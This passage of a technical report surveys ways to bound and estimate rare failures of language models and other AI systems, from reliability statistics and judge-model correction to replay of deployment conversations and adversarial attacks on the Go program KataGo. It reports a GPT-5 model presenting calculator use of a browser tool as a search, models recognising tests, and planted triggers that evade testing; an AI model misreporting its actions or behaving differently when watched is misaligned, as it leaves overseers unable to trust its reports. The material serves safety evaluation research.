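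The flat prior gives ten times as much weight to rates between 10 and 20 failures an hour as to rates between 0 and 1, which nobody would believe of carefully built software. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that it was rather unrealistic, and asked what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude afterward that the system is reliable enough. In their example, the system needs an even chance of surviving a million hours, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failure. One of the priors that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

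Passing a 1,000-hour test adds little evidence that a system fails only once in a million hours on average, because less reliable systems would probably pass too. A system that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has a 90% chance of passing. Anyone who is confident of the million-hour figure after the test must have been nearly as confident before it, and needs to justify that confidence in some other way.

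### Probability of perfection

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. They may have kept the design simple, inspected the code, or proved some of its properties. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that this kind of work is poor evidence for any particular failure rate, because its purpose is to remove all faults. It is better evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software contains no relevant faults and will therefore never fail.

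Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed how to combine this probability with a clean test record. Let $P$ be the probability of perfection before testing, and let $q$ be the failure probability per demand if the software does have faults. After $n$ clean demands, the chance of surviving $m$ more is

$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^n}.$$

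The denominator is the chance of passing the test, and the numerator is the chance of passing it and then surviving the further demands. Nobody knows $q$, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. If $P$ is 50% and there are as many further demands as there were in the test, the chance of surviving them is at least 83%, compared with 50% under the flat prior. If $P$ is 90%, it is at least 97%.

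The chance of running without failure never falls below $P$, however long the period, because perfect software does not fail. This is useful for long-lived systems, but the result depends heavily on $P$. For the model with three million clean queries and a billion to come, a $P$ of 50% gives a worst case of 51%, so nearly all of that confidence was there before the first test.

One way to justify a high value of $P$ is to point to earlier products made by the same method, but engineers can know only that those products have not failed yet, and the new one may differ from them in some way that matters. Even if a method is known to have succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it will succeed again is only 11 in 12, or 92%, according to a calculation in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper that assumes no prior opinion. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines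 Disparate Evidence*, likewise found that excellent records of similar products raise confidence in a new one only modestly.

Proof can also support a safety claim, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that, for driverless cars, other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs to make up for the shortage of test miles.

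A single failure reduces the probability that a product is perfect to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers should abandon an argument based on that probability when the product fails.

The argument is weak for language models. A model that samples its output usually gives at least a tiny probability to words that would begin a harmful answer, so its failure probability is rarely exactly zero. Many models in public use have also already failed under attack. Strigini and Povyakalo also allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure probability so small that it hardly matters over the system's life. For a model answering a billion queries a day, that probability would have to be far below one in a billion per query, and it is hard to see how experience with earlier models could support such a claim. A small program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount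 is a much better candidate for perfection than the model whose payments it checks.

### Representative cases

In the nuclear example, the utility owned a simulator, and both sides accepted that it produced demands in the same proportions as the reactor would. Few developers of AI systems have a simulator that is accepted as representative.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one in the test record. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records leave out maintenance work because it seems irrelevant to ordinary use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the software will fail there, even though the customer's inputs otherwise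 match the supplier's records.

Conditions that nobody thinks of as inputs can also affect how a system behaves. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer that had tried to keep its software from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it had succeeded. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A chatbot developer's best available sample of test queries is probably a random draw from last month's traffic. But next month's users will ask about new events, paste in new kinds of document and try tricks they have found online. The bound on the failure rate holds for last month's mix of queries, and the developer needs a separate reason to extend it to next month's. Even if the queries are perfectly representative, the model's behaviour in the tests won't be if it can recognise that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

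### Independent tests

Littlewood and Wright called independence an idealisation even for the reactor, though a reasonable one. Real demands on the shutdown system are far apart, and the system restarts between them, so it probably retains nothing from one demand to the next.

Tests of language models often break this premise in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a developer asks each of 30,000 questions 100 times, making three million queries. If the failures are unlikely outputs that could follow any question, the repetitions are useful and the bound is one in a million. If the model always fails on a few questions and never on the rest, the repetitions add no information. The developer then has only 30,000 tests, and the bound is one in 10,000. Paraphrases of the same question can have a similar effect.

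Conversations raise a related problem, because each answer depends on what came before. Ladkin and Littlewood handle software of this kind by treating everything between restarts as a single input. For a chatbot, a whole conversation would count as one demand, so a test with three million messages in conversations of 30 messages each would contain 100,000 demands. If the chatbot remembers users between conversations, even whole conversations are not fully separate.

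Statisticians can partly relax the assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat the chance of a failure directly after another failure as a separate unknown. Their model accounts for failures that cluster in time, but it would not by itself reveal that two differently worded questions probe the same hidden weakness.

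### An unchanged system

A record of tests without failure applies only to the version of the system that was tested. When the system fails a test, the developer normally fixes the fault, which creates a new version.

Littlewood and Wright showed that giving the new version the same test again can be too lenient, because an early failure lowers confidence in the quality of the whole system. In their calculation for the reactor, a system that fails on demand 1,000 should then pass another 5,635 demands, compared with 4,602 in the original test. (Their Bayesian method gives one fewer than the 4,603 above.) The next test should be shorter than the original only if the failure comes after demand 2,033.

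A developer who keeps testing new versions until one passes may get a pass by chance. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. If a developer tests 100 versions, all with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A reader who sees only the passing result would take it as strong evidence, so developers should also publish the number of attempts.

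Littlewood and Wright's rule doesn't account for the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault, and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. Repairs also bring smaller gains over time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Removing one such fault makes almost no difference to reliability, while a mistake in the repair could cause failures every day.

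Developers often repair language models through further training, which can alter weights the model uses for all its answers. So they have less reason than a programmer who has corrected one line to expect the rest of the system to stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to apply earlier evidence to a new version of a driverless car, or to the same car in a new environment, but the assessor must already know something about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

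### A correct judge

For the reactor, both sides accepted that they could tell whether the system had handled each demand correctly. For a language model, this is usually the weakest of the four premises. A person who judged one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25,000 years to judge three billion answers, so developers use another model as the judge. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that this was making doubts about the test equipment and the judge more important.

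Suppose three million outputs contain three real failures, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs. It will raise about 3,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches all three failures, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, and the measured failure rate is about 1,000 times too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) finds the same effect for more common events. When 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

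There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models that act as judges. Let $a$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $s$ the share of real failures that it flags, and $f$ the share of good outputs that it flags. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, then

$$a=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

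With exact values for $s$ and $f$, the formula is right on average. But the number of false alarms varies by chance from one test to another, by about 110 in either direction, which is far more than three real failures. The developer also has to estimate $f$. If people check 10,000 good outputs and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten, the uncertainty in $f$ amounts to roughly 1,900 alarms in either direction over three million outputs.

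The correction is also unreliable when the judge is poor. If the judge flags real failures hardly more often than good outputs, $s-f$ is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the boundaries of a task, uses a judge that flags too often. It reports the corrected rate only as a check on its main results, which include a lower bound that counts only violations a program could verify.

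False alarms are at least visible. People could review all 3,000 of them in 250 hours at five minutes each, and would probably find the three real failures among them. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because they lie among the 2,997,000 outputs that nobody reads. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of the real failures and raises no false alarms, a clean series limits the rate of caught failures, $sp$, to $3/n$. The bound on all failures is therefore

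$$p\approx\frac{3}{sn}.$$

A judge that detects only one failure in five raises the upper bound on the failure rate fivefold, so three million tests with no detected failures would be consistent with up to 5,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. If the judge detects no failures, the tests set no bound.

A series of tests can show no failures because the check misses them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations. By the rule of three, that result would limit the share of faulty conversations to 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check failed conversations only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the model acting as judge noted suspected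 bugs in 125, but all 220 passed because the software did not use its notes to decide the result. This is one company's account of one product, and the human reviewers may have made mistakes too, but the finding that the software ignored the judge's notes does not depend on their judgement.

A developer can look for such gaps by planting known failures among the outputs. If the judge catches all of 300 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the share it misses, though only for failures like the planted ones. The developer also needs to record which type of mistake the judge makes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records of a monitor that decides when to override a driverless car's plans. They found that records which count the monitor's mistakes without separating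 false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their method still assumes that somebody has labelled every case correctly. Correct labelling is difficult when the monitor makes the car brake, because a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary.

The bank with the fee assistant has an easier task than most. If the assistant must give each fee as a number in a fixed place, a short program can compare its answers to the two forms of a question almost without error. The bank could then test the limit of one in 100,000 with 300,000 pairs of answers. No comparable program can decide whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

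## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

A developer that cannot run three billion test queries can still learn about failures that never appeared in its tests. Researchers can measure how close a model came to failing on each query it passed, since it may have come much closer on some than on others. They can also test a version of the model that fails more often and correct for the difference, or test a new model before release on real conversations from the previous one.

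### Extending a line from the worst queries

Some queries are far more likely than others to make a model misbehave, and as users send more queries, the highest probability of misbehavior among them tends to rise. Jones and colleagues found that this rise follows a regular pattern, so a developer can forecast it from a small test. The developer first measures each test query's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that it makes the model misbehave, and ranks the queries from highest to lowest. The developer then converts the ten highest probabilities into scores, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and plots each score against the logarithm of the query's rarity. Rarity is the number of test queries divided by the query's rank, so in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query has a rarity of 1,000 and the second worst a rarity of 500. Finally, the developer fits a straight line to the ten points and extends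 it to predict the score of the worst query in 100,000.

On such a line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the query at the top 1% mark fails with probability 0.0001 and the query at the top 0.1% mark with probability 0.001. Between them, $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again forecasts $-\ln p$ at the top 0.01% mark, and each further tenfold increase repeats the multiplication.

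| Worst query in | $-\ln p$ | Elicitation probability $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Running each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably produce no failures, but the worst query among 100,000 would fail about one time in 50.

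The double logarithm keeps the forecasts within the range of possible probabilities. With a single logarithm, the forecast would grow tenfold at every step, reach 100% at the worst query in a million and exceed it after that. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, also gives a reason to expect a straight line. According to the theory, the highest values of many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that language models should follow the Gumbel shape, but the main support is that the forecasts worked fairly well.

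To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked it against a set of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which software can calculate without sampling answers. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

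The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Ten points are not many, and in the example above the 0.1% mark depends on a single query. If that query's measured probability were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would rise from 2% to 6%.

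The checks covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion a day is a millionfold increase, and a linear trend that holds over the smaller increase may not hold over the larger one. The method also requires future queries to come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, although they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. Finally, the forecast depends on risk rising gradually from one query to the next. Test queries give no warning of a planted trigger, because they all score near zero and the trigger scores near one.

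### Sampling from a version that fails more often

Measuring an elicitation probability of 0.0001 by repeating a question takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, testing five small models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they first took each model's most likely answer and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

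| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and a single false alarm is enough to put a safe request in the last column. But Olmo's figure is only 17.9%, so if the judge is about equally reliable on every model's answers, false alarms can explain at most that share of requests for any model.

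Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then gives each answer a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge counts the answer as a failure and 0 if not. For $k$ answers from the altered version, the estimated elicitation probability of the original is

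$$\hat{r}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version, which therefore gives one once in ten tries. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is $50\times 0.001/500=0.0001$, which matches the original model's true rate. Sampling 500 answers from the original model instead would have had a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

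In practice, the weight varies between answers because it is a product of ratios, one for every word, and small differences compound. If the two versions' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 words, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000. A few answers with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. The altered version may also almost never produce one kind of harmful answer that the original produces. If that kind accounts for half the risk, most estimates will be about half the true value, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. The formula is still right on average, but only because such an answer is very occasionally sampled and has a huge weight.

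Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, needing only 500 answers for probabilities of about one in 10,000. The direct-sampling estimates they compared against were rough at that probability, since 10,000 samples contain only one such failure on average. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Their lowest estimates, such as five in a trillion, have no independent check.

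Estimates that need less computation also make it practical to compare different wordings of the same request. Another model rephrased 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguard, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% for the worst paraphrase. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will respond to another.

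A developer can estimate the risk for many wordings of a request and use those estimates to forecast the worst case among the remaining wordings. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of paraphrases to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a query above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. This was probably an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups. The method needs access to the model's weights, which most outside testers lack. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

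### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting is a way to estimate the probability of a very unlikely event by breaking it into a series of fairly likely steps. If samples pass through six stages on the way to a failure, and one in ten gets from each stage to the next, the probability of the failure is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6=\text{one in a million}.$$

With 1,000 samples at each stage, about 100 survive to the next, which is enough to estimate each survival rate. The software then copies and varies the survivors to bring the total back to 1,000 before continuing. The method requires a score that measures how close each sample is to failing.

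In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal states of very small models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's first choice, with true probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. A method that finds no failures reports a probability of zero, and the logarithmic scores that earlier researchers used to grade such estimates are undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can expect a better score by reporting anything other than their best estimate.

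The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the earlier method could win because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about nerve-agent recipes might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, while one with a limited budget for investigating false alarms might not.

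A weighted ensemble applies a similar idea to answers while the model is still writing them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once from the original model and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure, judging partly by the model's internal state. Then they copy answers in groups with few and drop some from groups with many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability.

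Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious and together carry 1% of the probability. The software copies them until there are 500, each with a weight of $0.01/500=0.00002$. If five of the 500 finished answers are failures, the estimate is $5\times0.00002=0.0001$. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the software groups the answers. Poor grouping only makes it less precise, but a single test may then find no failures and give an estimate of zero. The method also uses no altered model whose blind spots could distort the result, and the tester can reuse the same answers if the definition of failure changes.

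*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) introduces another form of importance sampling and tests it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, the lowest with reliable reference values. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ that a program could easily check, such as certain words appearing in the text, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But in the smaller of the two models tested, 5% of estimates for such events were typically wrong by a factor of 16 or more. The larger model had about 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

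Yang and colleagues also tried a technique from physics that Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) had adapted in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. The technique repeatedly cuts an answer at some point, generates a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result. Dorman and colleagues had used it to study how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Yang and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own.

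### Replaying real conversations

Someone still has to choose the queries for all these estimates, but developers can avoid much of that choice by taking queries from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details and picks user messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and has the new model write the next reply. A judge model labels the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model so that OpenAI can check its forecasts.

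The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

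OpenAI's usual test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and it covers only forbidden content. The researchers compared it with replay on categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. Across all tracked categories, replay was right 84% of the time.

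Predicting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half the forecasts were off by less than a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall. Replay had the better forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay had the better forecast in eight. Developers most need warning of these larger changes, but they cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

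The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Even when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates did not match those in actual use. Without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

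Replayed conversations also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records as real use or evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For six conventional kinds of test, including public coding and mathematics benchmarks, the rate ranged from 98.9% to 100%. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named solution.py often made the tests recognizable. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations are encouraging, but a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

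Writing realistic conversations from scratch is difficult. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test of an agent that helps customers manage payment cards, in which a simulator played the customers. It reports that customers used 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. The simulator still identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, so simulated customers may be good enough for choosing between versions even when they estimate the failure rate poorly.

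Agents that use tools are harder to replay because the files, code and services they use may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a judge was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When the imitating model did not have the extra information, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

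Auditors without access to private records can replay public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Public conversations could therefore give auditors a rough estimate, at least for a chatbot.

The main limitation is sample size. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion queries a day, a failure could happen nearly 5,000 times a day and still be too rare to measure. The data also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where people may use the model differently. New features and world events can also change the queries people send. The researchers found little benefit in simulating more than one reply, but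 simulating only one cannot be expected to catch a failure that develops over later replies.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly and gives priority to the ones most likely to happen. Engineers first developed it for software that prevents aircraft collisions. A simulator runs the system through a scene while a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's sudden step. If the disturbances are $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the program looks for a sequence that ends in failure and has the highest value of

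$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The program scores each crash by the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances that led to it. A crash that needs three independent disturbances with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it would score higher than a crash that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million. The method is therefore well suited to finding unusual combinations of ordinary conditions.

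If the program finds several distinct sequences that end in failure, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the failure rate. The real rate may be much higher because the program can miss other sequences, and a search that finds no failures sets no upper bound. The probabilities come from the simulator, which engineers can base on measurements for things like wind and sensor errors, but nobody has comparable data on every sentence a chatbot's users might type.

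Jones and colleagues point to similar weaknesses in searches for harmful prompts. A search can find cases too rare to come up in use, and it can miss others by covering the wrong prompts. Searching is still useful, because developers can study and fix the failures it finds without knowing how common they are.

### Which rare failures each method can miss

The methods cover different parts of the five kinds of rarity, so a developer that uses only one of them leaves known gaps.

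| Method | What it can estimate or find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Unlikely outputs, and infrequent inputs whose risk rises smoothly from that of the tested queries | Values outside the tested range, and combinations or attacks unlike the test queries |
| Importance sampling and weighted ensembles | Unlikely outputs for a chosen query | The other four kinds, unless someone supplies the right query |
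| Replay | Any failure that recent use would produce often enough | Failures below the detection limit, conditions that have not yet occurred, and new attacks |
| Adaptive stress testing | Infrequent inputs and unusual combinations that the simulator can produce | Conditions missing from the simulator, and attacks that would almost never arise by chance |

Values outside the tested range are the largest gap. If no test conversation lasts ten hours, the first three methods have no data on the tenth hour. Adaptive stress testing can try such a conversation only if the simulator stays realistic that long.

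### Scattered and systematic failures

The choice between these methods also depends on how a model's failures are distributed. Suppose two models each fail on one query in 10,000. The first has the same small chance of failing on every query. The second fails only on one topic, which accounts for one query in 10,000, but it fails on that topic every time. Replaying 100,000 conversations would show about ten failures for either model, but repeating a single question would rarely expose the second model's fault. If a news story made that topic ten times as common, the second model's failure rate would rise tenfold, while the first model's would stay the same.

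Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, they divided errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick different answers on different tries. Researchers called variance's share of the total error "incoherence" and found that it grew as tasks became harder and reasoning longer. They concluded that failures of future models may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

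That would help repeated sampling, which finds scattered failures easily. But the share of error that comes from variance doesn't measure the size of the error, as the LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" by this definition, which doesn't show whether it will pursue harmful goals. The share can also grow while systematic errors get worse, as when a model's squared bias doubles and its variance increases tenfold. RobertM further argued that the paper basically assumes away models that deceive people deliberately. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

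Two other posts question the interpretation of the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the main experiment does not establish the paper's conclusion, because it groups benchmark questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Questions that lead to long reasoning may differ from the rest in other ways, though Hägele and colleagues say they controlled for difficulty. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but objects that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies.

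Averages over exam questions are weak evidence about rare failures. More direct evidence suggests that many failures depend partly on the prompt and partly on chance. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer about xenophobia ranged from one in a million to 19% depending on the wording, so certain phrasings made failure much more likely but not certain. Calculator hacking was a recognisable pattern of behaviour, yet it appeared in only 35 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies.

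A developer can repeat each query that has failed once to see how often the model fails on it. If the model rarely fails again, repeating other queries more times will probably reveal similar failures. If it fails nearly every time, the developer will learn more by varying the query to see how far the problem extends.

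## Robustness under persistent attack and long use

A system is robust only relative to a particular set of changes in its input, so anyone who claims that a system is robust has to specify that set. The larger the set, the stronger the claim. For an image classifier, the set might contain every change to the pixels below a certain size. For a chatbot, it might contain every rewording that keeps the meaning of a question, or every conversation of up to 20 messages.

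### Average case, worst case and effort

Let $x$ be an input from ordinary use and $S(x)$ the set of versions of it that the claim covers. Let $h(x')$ be 1 if the system fails on version $x'$ and 0 if not. There are then two failure rates:

$$\text{average case}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{x'\in S(x)}h(x')\Big],\qquad \text{worst case}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}h(x')\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over inputs. The average-case rate is the chance that a version picked at random fails, and the worst-case rate is the share of inputs for which at least one version fails.

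Suppose customers can word each question to the bank's fee assistant in 1,000 ways, and for every question exactly one wording makes the assistant quote too low a fee. The average-case failure rate is 0.1%, but the worst-case rate is 100% because every question has a wording that fails. A customer who wants to hold the bank to a low written quote needs only that one wording. Trying the wordings in random order takes about 500 attempts on average, or under an hour and a half at ten seconds each.

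Robustness can also be measured by the time, money or computing power an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate. If the bank let each customer ask only five questions a day, the worst-case rate would still be 100%, but the search would take about 100 days.

Testers cannot find the worst case for a large system by trying every input, so they search for failures instead. A successful attack shows that a certain amount of effort is enough to cause a failure, although an easier attack may exist. If an attack is unsuccessful, testers learn only that this attacker did not succeed with this amount of effort.

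### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. Go also looked like a favourable case for robustness, because an opponent can only make legal moves and the programs had trained against copies of themselves that were trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

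KataGo normally searches ahead before each move and plays better the more positions it searches. With search switched off, it lost 99.9% of games to the first attacking program, which was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

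Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting that already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

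The new attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise played badly and lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

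In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The attacker's win rate dropped steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later version. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against that same version, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

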